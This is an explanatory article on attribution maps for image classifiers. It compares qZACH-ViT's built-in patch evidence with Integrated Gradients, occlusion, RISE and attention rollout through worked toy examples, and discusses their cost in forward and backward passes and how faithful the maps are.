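# Built-in and post-hoc explanations of image classifiers: what they cost and how faithful they are

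## What is a built-in explanation, and how does it differ from a post-hoc one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of blood cell seen under a microscope. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, come from training on labelled examples. Anyone with the model file can inspect the arithmetic, but it has hundreds of thousands or billions of parameters, and reading them does not tell a person why the model assigned a picture to a particular class. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why. For images, the explanation is usually an attribution map, which gives each pixel or small region a score intended to estimate how much it mattered to the model's output. The scores are normally displayed as a heat map over the image.

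Some classifiers produce such a map while making the prediction, but most need a separate method to compute it afterwards.

### One image on its way through a classifier

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small classifier built for medical images, such as microscope pictures of blood cells. The model is a vision transformer, a type of network that starts by cutting the image into small squares called patches. A blood cell picture of 224 by 224 pixels is cut into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total, each 16 pixels wide. A learned formula turns the pixel values of each patch into a list of 128 numbers, called the patch's token. After that, the model works only with tokens.

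The tokens then go through two blocks built around self-attention. For each token, the block computes a set of weights over all 196 tokens and uses them to mix information from the others into that token. A token that began as a piece of the cell's nucleus may end up containing a lot of information about the background. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which studies text models, points out that this mixing increases from layer to layer, so a position deep in the network no longer represents only the part of the input where it started.

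At the end, the model combines the tokens into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Computing the logits from the pixels is called a forward pass. A backward pass starts from one logit and applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The result is the gradient, which gives the rate at which that logit would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training uses backward passes to adjust the parameters, and some explanation methods use them to score pixels.

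An attribution map for the blood cell has 196 scores, or 50,176 if the method scores every pixel. Software often smooths the 196 scores into a fine-grained heat map, which Angelakis warns can look more precise than the evidence under it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the parts of the input, so the map applies to only one image, one class and one model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show a photograph of two birds in which a standard network detected a bird and also a person. Their map for "person" put most of the evidence on the left-hand bird. The bird is obviously not a person, but the map may well be correct about which part of the image led the network to that answer.

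Every heat map also depends on what the image is compared with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines each pixel's contribution relative to a reference input, typically an all-black image. Other methods cover parts of the picture with grey, and the choice affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Either some of those maps misdescribe the model or they measure different things, and the heat maps alone don't show which.

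### Where the map comes from

A built-in explanation, which much of the literature calls intrinsic, is an attribution map read from quantities that the model computes while making its prediction. A post-hoc explanation is a map that a separate procedure makes from an already trained model. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for microscope slides of tissue. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) also makes it, but calls the built-in approach active and the post-hoc approach passive.

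In Angelakis's model, each patch receives an evidence score for every class, and averaging those scores yields the logit. The map consists of these patch scores, which the model computes anyway to make its prediction. However, developers must design and train the classifier this way from the start. Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, leaves the trained network unchanged. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier can often run a post-hoc method on it, but would have to change the model to get a built-in map.

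*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of "intrinsic", which requires the parts that serve as the explanation to be part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The raw patch scores in Angelakis's model meet this definition because changing one changes the logit. The heat map shown to users is a rescaled copy of those scores, so changing it would not affect the output.

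Attention is hard to classify as either built-in or post hoc. Innani and colleagues class attention weights as intrinsic, at least procedurally, because the model computes them during the forward pass. Abnar and Zuidema call attention rollout post hoc, though it uses only attention weights, which it multiplies through the layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the end. The two labels are compatible because the model uses the weights to make its prediction but never uses the product that rollout later calculates.

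### Built-in does not mean cheap

Whether an explanation is built-in or post-hoc is separate from how fast it is to compute, and both are separate from whether the method needs access to the inside of the model or only to its outputs. Innani and colleagues already treat an explanation's origin and its dependence on the model's internals as independent axes. The number of passes through the model is a third axis.

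| Map | Origin | Passes for one map | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch evidence in qZACH-ViT | Built-in | One forward, the same one that makes the prediction | Internals |
| Attention rollout | Post-hoc | One forward | Internals (attention weights) |
| Integrated Gradients | Post-hoc | Many, forward and backward | Internals (gradients) |
| RISE | Post-hoc | Many forward, one per random mask | Outputs only |
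| Occlusion | Post-hoc | Many forward, one per covered region | Outputs only |

The built-in map and rollout differ only in origin, since both take one forward pass and read internal quantities. Rollout and Integrated Gradients differ mainly in the number of passes. Rollout takes one, while Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. RISE scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image and recording the class score each time. Like Integrated Gradients, it needs many passes, but it uses only the model's scores and no internal quantities.

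The table has no built-in map that takes many passes and no one-pass map made without access to the classifier's internals. The definition allows the first. For example, a classifier that averaged its predictions over a hundred masked copies of the image could have a built-in map, and the same hundred passes would produce both the prediction and the map. The second is harder because a single run returns only one score per class, which is not enough to rank 196 patches. The known way around this is an amortised explainer, a second network trained to output in one pass a map that would otherwise take many.

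The access a user needs, shown in the access column, also depends on what the developer has the model return. If it returns its built-in map with the class scores, the user needs no access to its internals.

### Why cost has two units

The number of forward passes depends on the method and its settings, so it is the same on a laptop and in a data centre. It also shows how the amount of computation grows. Innani and colleagues note that RISE-style methods need thousands of forward passes for one digitised tissue slide. However, the number of passes is a rather poor guide to how long a user will wait.

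Angelakis timed several methods on the same trained models. RISE took 45.6 milliseconds per image with 128 masks, and Integrated Gradients took 623.4 with only 32 steps, nearly fourteen times as long. The gap is probably due to batching, which means processing many images at once, because the backward pass in each Integrated Gradients step is unlikely to produce so large a difference alone. One forward pass with the built-in map took 9.9 milliseconds, so 128 passes in sequence would have taken more than a second, and RISE must have processed its masked copies in batches. Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses one forward and one backward pass, took 21.1 milliseconds. Thirty-two times that is 675, close to the time measured for Integrated Gradients, which suggests that its steps ran one at a time.

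In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed thirteen post-hoc methods across eight networks and found the opposite order, with Integrated Gradients averaging 480 milliseconds and RISE 670. Occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time, took 11 seconds per image in their benchmark and 81.4 milliseconds in Angelakis's. These times depend on the settings, code, model and machine as well as the method, so they mean little for a different set-up. The most important comparison for the idea that built-in maps are faster is with attention rollout, which Angelakis measured at 11.3 milliseconds, 1.4 more than the built-in map.

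### Looking right and being right

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that papers on explanation often treat as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output.

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still look wrong to people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. Suppose a classifier labels it "car" mostly because of the road. A map that highlights the road is then faithful, but most people would think it was a mistake. Anyone who grades maps by how well they fit the car will prefer a misleading one that outlines the car. With a real network, nobody knows beforehand which parts of the image it uses. Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients also gave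 credit to pixels on the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly. The network may have used the leaf as context, or the method may have been wrong, and we can't tell which by looking at the picture.

An explanation can also look plausible without depending on the classifier. In the 1,000 photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the labelled object was usually large and near the centre, so a point chosen at random landed inside the box around it about 61% of the time. A program that only painted a bright spot in the middle of every picture would produce sensible-looking explanations for a great many of them.

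A convincing but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when somebody acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction about reoffending with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. They conclude that human judgement of a map's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. It is less clear what should replace that judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxy measures that make different assumptions and can give different results. For images, the common proxy is to alter the parts that a map ranks highest and check whether the class score changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful,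 since every explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no.

Does a map that is faster to compute, or one that is built in, show more accurately what the model used? There is no obvious reason to think that speed makes a map more accurate. The fastest map in Angelakis's comparison, at 0.4 milliseconds, consisted of random scores that he included as a control.

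One argument for built-in maps is that, as Innani and colleagues put it, a post-hoc explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model, so the explanation and the model may diverge. Cynthia Rudin has argued on related grounds for models that are interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that somebody still has to verify that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, which researchers considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on it.

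Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect on the prediction. The last layer's attention weights, which the model used to make the prediction, had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with those effects. Attention rollout, calculated afterwards, had a correlation of 0.71. This is weak evidence about image classifiers in general, because it comes from one small text model and one measure of importance, and the results varied widely between sentences. But it does show that a quantity used in the prediction can rank the parts of the input less accurately than one calculated later. Jacovi and Goldberg advise putting both kinds of explanation through the same tests.

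## How do Integrated Gradients, RISE, occlusion and attention rollout work, and what does each cost?

Applying a post-hoc method to a made-up, one-line classifier is the easiest way to see what the method measures. Suppose a picture of a blood cell has three patches. Patches a and b each show one lobe of the nucleus, and patch c shows background. Each patch has the value 1 when visible and 0 when covered.

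The first of two example classifiers recognises the cell from a single lobe. Its class score is f = a + b − ab, which equals 1 if at least one lobe is visible and 0 otherwise. The second needs both lobes, so its score is f = ab. Neither uses patch c, and both give a score of 1 when all three patches are visible.

### Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient needs the least compute, one forward and one backward pass. It fails on the classifier that needs only one lobe. When both lobes are visible, slightly changing either one doesn't affect the score, so every patch has a gradient of zero and the map is blank. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is 0, even though the input raised the output to 1.

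Their solution was to average the gradient over a series of images that lead from a reference input to the actual image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the reference input, xᵢ and x′ᵢ are their values at pixel i, and F is the class score. The number α runs from 0 to 1. If the reference is black, x′ + α(x − x′) is the image at a fraction α of its full brightness. The ∂ expression is the gradient of the class score with respect to pixel i, and the integral averages this gradient over these brightness levels.

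A program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

1. Choose the class and the reference input.
2. Make m images at equal intervals between the reference and the picture, the last being the picture itself.
3. Run each one forward through the model and then backward from the class score.
4. Average the m gradients at each pixel, multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and add up the results for the pixel's red, green and blue values.

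As the three-patch picture goes from 0 to 1, every patch has the same value, α. For the classifier that needs one lobe, the gradient for patch a is 1 − b, or 1 − α, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½. Patch b also gets ½, and patch c gets 0. For the classifier that needs both lobes, the gradient for patch a is b, or α, which rises from 0 to 1 and also averages ½. Patch b again gets ½ and patch c gets 0, so the two classifiers get the same map.

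In both cases the scores add up to 1, the difference between the class scores of the picture and the empty reference. Integrated Gradients always has this property, called completeness, because the small changes in a function along a path add up to its total change. With a finite number of steps it holds only approximately. For the classifier that needs both lobes, 20 steps give each lobe 0.525, so the total is 1.05, an error of 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps keep the error within 5% on real networks. They advise users to check the total and take more steps if it is off, and they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The method takes m forward and m backward passes, and the check takes one more forward pass for the reference.

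The user also has to decide which output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues explained the softmax probability in their object-recognition example, whereas Sarpong and Commey's survey defines the methods using the logit, so the pixel scores add up to a different total in each case. The user must also decide how to handle negative scores. In one retina image, the interior of the lesions had negative scores and the edges had positive ones, so a display that dropped the signs would have given a different impression of what the network responded to.

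The main objection is that a black reference gives every black pixel a score of zero, no matter how much the classifier depends on it, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sarpong and Commey point out that black pixels are features in image models. In a stained blood smear, the nucleus is usually the darkest part of the cell, so a black reference would tend to understate its importance.

Sundararajan and colleagues reply that people always judge a cause against its absence, so some reference is unavoidable. They ask for one that has a class score near zero and carries no signal. This is a good argument for using a reference, but it gives little reason to choose a black image, and they concede that an image of random noise would also qualify. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative that averages over many references taken from the training images. The result depends less on any one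 reference, but the comparison changes because "absent" now means "replaced by a typical image".

The straight path from the reference to the image is also open to question. Very dim images along it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients there can be more or less arbitrary. Other paths between the same two images give the same total but divide it differently among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with axioms, rules that any reasonable attribution should satisfy. One requires two networks with identical outputs to get identical maps, and another requires inputs with identical roles and values to get equal scores. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of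 axioms that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods.

Even with the repaired proofs, the user still has to choose which axioms to accept. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both inputs starting from zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

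### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the classification depended most on the wheel, even though the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork.

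Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability itself, so low values marked the important places. Sarpong and Commey write the method as a drop in the score:

φ(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

where p is the region under the square, f is the class score and φ(p) is the region's importance. The procedure is to cover one region, run the model, subtract the new score from the original one, restore the region and move on.

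For the classifier that needs only one lobe, covering either lobe leaves the score at 1, so all three patches get 0. For the classifier that needs both, covering either lobe drops the score from 1 to 0, so the map is 1, 1, 0. These values add up to 2, but the model's score was 1, so occlusion does not have completeness.

The user chooses the size of the square, how far it moves each time and its fill value. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues, who filled the square with random pixel values instead of grey. Each position takes one forward pass, so the size and step determine the number of passes. On a 224 × 224 image, 16-pixel squares placed side by side take 14 × 14 = 196 passes. Moving the square 8 pixels at a time takes 27 × 27 = 729 passes. Most pixels then fall under several squares,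 so the user also has to combine their scores, normally by averaging. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-pixel square with 8-pixel steps when they compared occlusion with RISE, which takes 441 passes if the square stays inside the image.

The biggest problem with occlusion is that it can produce a blank map for a classifier that plainly uses the nucleus. Natural images contain a lot of redundancy, and if a network can recognise a cell from several parts, covering one will hardly change its output. In occlusion's defence, the zeros are correct, since neither lobe was necessary while the other was visible. Occlusion measures the effect of losing one region, so it can show whether a particular smudge changed a diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to where the evidence is. A larger square helps if the redundant parts are next to each other, but it makes the map coarser. If they are far apart, the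 user would have to cover regions in pairs, and 196 patches make 19,110 pairs.

### RISE

RISE hides many regions at once. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the average class score over random maskings that leave that pixel visible, and they estimate it with the formula

S(λ) = 1/(E[M] × N) × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

where λ is a pixel and N is the number of masks. Each mask Mᵢ has a value for every pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for fully visible, and x ⊙ Mᵢ is the image after multiplying each pixel by its mask value. E[M] is the average mask value, or one half if the masks keep half of the image. The sum runs over all N masks. *Explaining by Removing*, a general treatment of methods that hide inputs, works through the same formula and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) confirms that it equals the mean prediction with the pixel included, as long as every mask value is exactly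 0 or 1.

In practice the masks have soft edges. The program starts with a 7 by 7 grid and gives each cell a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels, crops a random 224 by 224 area, multiplies the image by this mask and records the class score. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a coarse grid because hiding pixels one by one can make a network's score jump erratically, and would allow too many possible masks for any practical sample to cover. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and each mask takes one forward pass.

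The three-patch picture has only eight possible masks, so sampling is unnecessary. Four masks keep patch a, and the classifier that needs one lobe gives a score of 1 on all of them, so patch a gets 1. Patch b also gets 1. Four masks keep patch c, the background, and three of those also keep at least one lobe, so the background gets ¾. For the classifier that needs both lobes, two of the four masks that keep patch a also keep patch b, so each lobe gets ½. The background gets ¼.

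The patch that the classifier ignores scores ¾ because RISE gives an irrelevant patch the average score over all masks. This average is positive for any class that the model still detects in partly hidden images. RISE scores therefore have no natural zero, and only the differences between patches are meaningful. A moderately warm background is not moderate evidence for the class.

Using more masks makes the map less noisy. Suppose we use 128 random masks on the classifier that needs one lobe. The formula divides by 64, the expected number of masks that keep a given patch. The true score for patch a is 1, but it comes out as 0.91 if 58 masks happen to keep the patch and 1.09 if 70 do. Errors of that size are typical for 128 masks. They shrink with the square root of the number of masks, so halving the noise takes four times as many passes. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation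 and the noise, which they noticed especially in images with objects of different sizes.

The proportion of the image that the masks keep also matters. If they keep each patch with a probability of 90%, the lobes' lead over the background shrinks to 0.01 for the classifier that needs one lobe and 0.09 for the one that needs both. The result then looks more like occlusion, because most masks that hide a lobe hide only that lobe. Keeping too little is just as bad, because the masks rarely show everything the network needs. If a network needed ten particular grid cells at once, masks that keep half the cells would leave all ten visible about once in 1,024 masks. A run with 8,000 masks would have about eight informative images, and a run with 128 would most likely have none.

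Critics of RISE object mainly that its masked images resemble nothing in the training data. When black blotches cover parts of a cell, the classifier's scores may reflect the blotches as well as the missing tissue. Petsiuk and colleagues made the masks smooth partly to avoid sharp artificial edges, which reduces the problem but can't remove it. A better reply is that RISE records the model's actual responses and makes no assumption about its internals. It accurately measures how the model behaves on partly hidden images, but using it to explain the prediction for the complete image requires assuming that the model uses the same evidence there. Occlusion relies on a milder version of this assumption.

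### Three methods, three quantities

| Classifier | Integrated Gradients (a, b, c) | Occlusion (a, b, c) | RISE, half kept (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lobe suffices | ½, ½, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, ¾ |
| Needs both lobes | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, ¼ |

The maps disagree, even though the classifier is completely known and every calculation is correct, because each method measures something different. Integrated Gradients divides the total rise in the score among the patches. Occlusion measures how much the score drops when one patch is removed and the rest stay. RISE measures the average score when a patch is visible and the others are randomly shown or hidden.

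A pathologist might want to know whether the classifier would still recognise the cell with one lobe out of focus. The Integrated Gradients map doesn't show this, because it is the same for both classifiers. Once the user subtracts the background's score, the RISE maps are identical too, with each lobe scoring ¼. Occlusion does separate the two classifiers, but for the one that needs only a single lobe, its map doesn't show that the nucleus matters at all. So the low agreement between methods that Sarpong and Commey report doesn't by itself prove that some of the maps are wrong, because the methods measure different quantities. A user who picks a method for its speed is also choosing which quantity to measure.

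### Attention rollout

Rollout has no entry in the table because it cannot be calculated from f. It uses the attention weights inside a transformer, which can differ between two transformers with the same outputs. Rollout therefore violates the axiom that networks with identical outputs should get identical maps.

Abnar and Zuidema introduced the method in 2020 for text models. In the notation of Nishankar and colleagues, who applied it to images, the rule is

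R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_(L−1)

A_L is the matrix of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's heads, which are the several attention matrices a layer usually computes in parallel. The entry in row i and column j is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, so each row sums to 1. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, which adds each token's previous content to the output of attention. The factor ½ makes the rows sum to 1 again after I is added. R_L is the accumulated result after layer L, starting from R_0 = I.

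To compute attention rollout, a user runs the image through the model once, saves the attention weights of every layer, averages them across heads and multiplies the adjusted matrices together. Most vision transformers of the original design have a class token, an extra token used to predict the class. The map is that token's row in the resulting matrix.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the tokens stand for a left and a right patch, and let the classifier read its answer from the left token, so that no extra class token is necessary. In layer 1 the left token takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from the right one, and the right token takes 0.2 from the left one and 0.8 from itself. In layer 2 the shares are 0.2 and 0.8 for the left token and 0.4 and 0.6 for the right. Adding the identity and halving gives:

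| | Layer 1, adjusted | Layer 2, adjusted | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left token takes from left, right | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| Right token takes from left, right | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.24, 0.76 |

The entry 0.52 is the sum over two routes. The left patch's information can stay in the left token through both layers, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or move to the right token in layer 1 and return in layer 2, which gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The map for this image is therefore 0.52 for the left patch and 0.48 for the right. The last layer's raw attention reverses this order, with 0.2 for the left patch and 0.8 for the right.

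This calculation doesn't depend on the class, because rollout stops after layer 2, before a real model would convert the left token into one logit for "lymphocyte" and another for "monocyte". The map is 0.52 and 0.48 for both cell types, and replacing the final conversion with random numbers wouldn't change it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) also note this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, but their first objection is that rollout assumes attention combines linearly from layer to layer. It doesn't in a real transformer, and they find that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens as a result. They add that rollout ignores everything in the network except the attention weights and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, so the right patch would get 0.48 even if it lowered the lymphocyte score.

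*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies the rollout matrices themselves, uses "information flow" to mean only the flow that the rollout formula encodes. The real contents of the tokens may develop differently. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that they made many simplifying assumptions, and their results on a second text model justify the caution. On their small verb-number model, rollout's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the input gradients, against 0.46 for raw attention. On the second model, a version of the language model DistilBERT trained to judge the sentiment of sentences, the figures were only 0.13 and 0.09.

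Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, defend rollout on the grounds that it takes its numbers from the operations that move information between patches, whereas other methods reconstruct importance from outside signals such as gradients. They grant that the model never uses the matrix product that rollout computes. Their argument is a reason to expect rollout to suit transformers with global attention, but they say it does not guarantee that rollout beats a method like RISE. Relying on these operations also limits where rollout works. Six of the seven vision transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested had attention designs on which rollout is undefined.

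### Making rollout depend on the class

The lack of a class is fairly cheap to fix. Chefer and colleagues proposed weighting each attention matrix by its gradient, so that a connection counts only if strengthening it would raise the score of the chosen class. Their 2020 version combines the gradients with relevance propagation, a procedure that distributes the class score backwards through the layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified it to two formulas:

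Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā R

∇A is the matrix of gradients of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the small plus sign replaces negative values with zero. R again starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn.

Suppose that in the two-token model only the second layer's attention affects the score. In that layer, the left token's attention weights are 0.2 for the left patch and 0.8 for the right. Suppose the gradients of these two weights are −1 and 2 for "lymphocyte", and 3 and −1 for "monocyte". Multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative products to zero gives 0 and 1.6 for lymphocyte, and 0.6 and 0 for monocyte. Adding these to the left token's starting row of 1 and 0 gives 1 and 1.6 for lymphocyte, and 1.6 and 0 for monocyte. The right patch therefore has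 the higher value for lymphocyte and a value of zero for monocyte, whereas plain rollout produces the same map for both.

This takes one forward and one backward pass. The weighting also lets some heads count more than others, which Chefer and colleagues consider important because heads differ greatly in how much they matter, and a plain average distorts the map. But the method discards negative values, so a patch that counts against the class looks the same as an irrelevant one. Like the plain gradient map, it also uses the gradient only at the actual image, so it can miss evidence when the class score has stopped responding to small changes. Integrated Gradients takes many more passes to avoid this problem.

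Chefer and colleagues observed in 2020 that Integrated Gradients and several related methods gave similar maps in practice whichever class they started from, even though their formulas are class-specific. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the total attribution for each class, and two classes can have different totals but nearly the same pattern.

### Is attention an explanation?

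Rollout's critics and defenders both draw on an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that they do not. As Sarpong and Commey summarise the argument, one can often find very different attention weights that leave the prediction the same or nearly the same. If a model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, its actual weights are a doubtful explanation of that answer.

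For example, suppose two tokens have identical contents, v. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the mixture 0.9v + 0.1v = v, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Maps of these weights would be opposite even though the output is the same. Identical tokens are an extreme assumption, but Abnar and Zuidema point out that tokens deep in a transformer may all carry similar information after repeated mixing.

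Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. In Sarpong and Commey's account, they treat attention as one plausible explanation, without claiming it is the only one, and propose testing whether an attention pattern is plausible for the model in question. This is reasonable because the trained model may never produce weights that somebody constructs for a single input. If it wouldn't, those weights are rather weak evidence against the pattern it did produce.

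The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. In the example with identical tokens, the weights 0.9 and 0.1 correctly describe how much of each token went into the mixture, but they don't show how much the output depended on either. Jain and Wallace are right that the weights alone can't establish this dependence, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the weights may still tell us something about it. Abnar and Zuidema accept both points. The original criticism concerned recurrent text models, an older design that reads words in sequence, so it doesn't settle how well attention describes an image classifier. The same objection applies to rollout, though, because swapping the weights in the example would change its map without changing the prediction.

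### The number of passes

| Method | Example setting | Forward passes | Backward passes | Extra passes for another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 32 steps | 32 | 32 | 32 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 300 steps | 300 | 300 | 300 backward |
| Occlusion | 16-pixel squares, side by side | 196 | 0 | None |
| Occlusion | 16-pixel squares, 8-pixel steps | 729 | 0 | None |
| RISE | 8,000 masks | 8,000 | 0 | None |
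| Attention rollout | Any | 1 | 0 | None, same map |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Any | 1 | 1 | 1 backward |

Rollout needs only one forward pass, which can be the one that makes the prediction if the software saves the attention weights. Besides the scores of the occluded images, occlusion needs the score of the original image, which the user already has.

The number of classes to explain, covered in the last column, can change which method needs the least computation. A forward pass returns the scores of all classes together, so one set of masked images gives RISE or occlusion maps for every class without extra passes. Integrated Gradients needs a new set of backward passes for each additional class, because each backward pass computes the gradient of one class's score. It also needs new forward passes if the software has not kept the intermediate values. For one class, 32 steps of Integrated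 Gradients take much less computation than 196 occlusion passes. For eight classes, Integrated Gradients needs 32 forward and 256 backward passes, while occlusion still needs 196 forward passes.

The steps of Integrated Gradients don't depend on one another, and neither do the masks in RISE or the positions in occlusion, so all three methods can run in batches.

Pass counts leave out the computation done after the last pass. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output. Like rollout, it needs one forward pass, but they estimate that the later computation grows with dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for attention flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For 12 layers and 196 tokens, this is about 460,000 against 200 billion, ignoring constant factors.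 Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their 2020 experiments because it was too slow.

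## How can a network produce its explanation in the same pass as its prediction?

Post-hoc methods need extra computation because the score of an ordinary network is hard to divide among the parts of an image. A developer can avoid this problem by building a network whose score is easy to divide. In qZACH-ViT, the medical classifier by Angelakis, the score is an average of patch scores. In B-cos networks, it is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights that the network computes for each image. qZACH-ViT produces its explanation map in the forward pass, but a B-cos network also needs a backward pass to produce its map.

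### Scoring the patches before averaging them

Angelakis started from ZACH-ViT, an earlier model without a class token. ZACH-ViT averages the 196 tokens into one, passes the average through a small nonlinear network and computes the logits from the result. Averaging this early makes the logits hard to divide among the patches. Suppose two patches have the single numbers 2 and −4 as tokens, and the nonlinear step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The average is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, leaving no score to divide between the patches. If ReLU comes first, the tokens become 2 and 0, and their average is 1, all of which comes from the first patch. The two orders give different scores, so applying ReLU first creates a different model that needs its own training.

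qZACH-ViT uses the second order, and it scores the patches at two depths. After the first transformer block, a linear formula called an evidence head turns the token of each patch into one score per class:

eᵢ⁽¹⁾ = W₁hᵢ⁽¹⁾ + b₁

After the second block, the small nonlinear network processes each token separately and another evidence head scores the results:

eᵢ⁽²⁾ = W₂rᵢ⁽²⁾ + b₂

Here i is the number of the patch, h is its token after the first block, r is the output of the small network, and W and b are learned constants. The model averages the scores at each depth into a stage logit and mixes the two stage logits in fixed proportions:

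z⁽¹⁾ = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ⁽¹⁾

z⁽²⁾ = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ⁽²⁾

z = 0.25 z⁽¹⁾ + 0.75 z⁽²⁾

N is 196, the number of patches. Each patch therefore has a combined raw score of 0.25eᵢ⁽¹⁾ + 0.75eᵢ⁽²⁾, and the logit is the average of these scores. Unlike the completeness of Integrated Gradients, this equality involves no approximation and no reference input. Angelakis checked it on the trained architecture and found no error at the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

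The same forward pass computes the patch scores for every class, so showing a map for "monocyte" next to the one for "lymphocyte" requires no further passes. Two-class tasks have a single logit, and the sign of the evidence indicates which class it supports.

### The displayed map is not the raw evidence

Users don't see the raw scores. For the class in question, Angelakis first converts the scores of each stage into positive shares with the softmax formula, applied across patches instead of classes, and then mixes the two sets of shares:

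Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ = exp(eᵢ⁽¹⁾) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ⁽¹⁾), and likewise for Aᵢ⁽²⁾

Aᵢ = 0.25 Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ + 0.75 Aᵢ⁽²⁾

An invented image with four patches is enough to follow the numbers through.

| Patch | Stage 1 evidence | Stage 2 evidence | Combined raw evidence | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.483 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.178 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | −1.75 | 0.024 |
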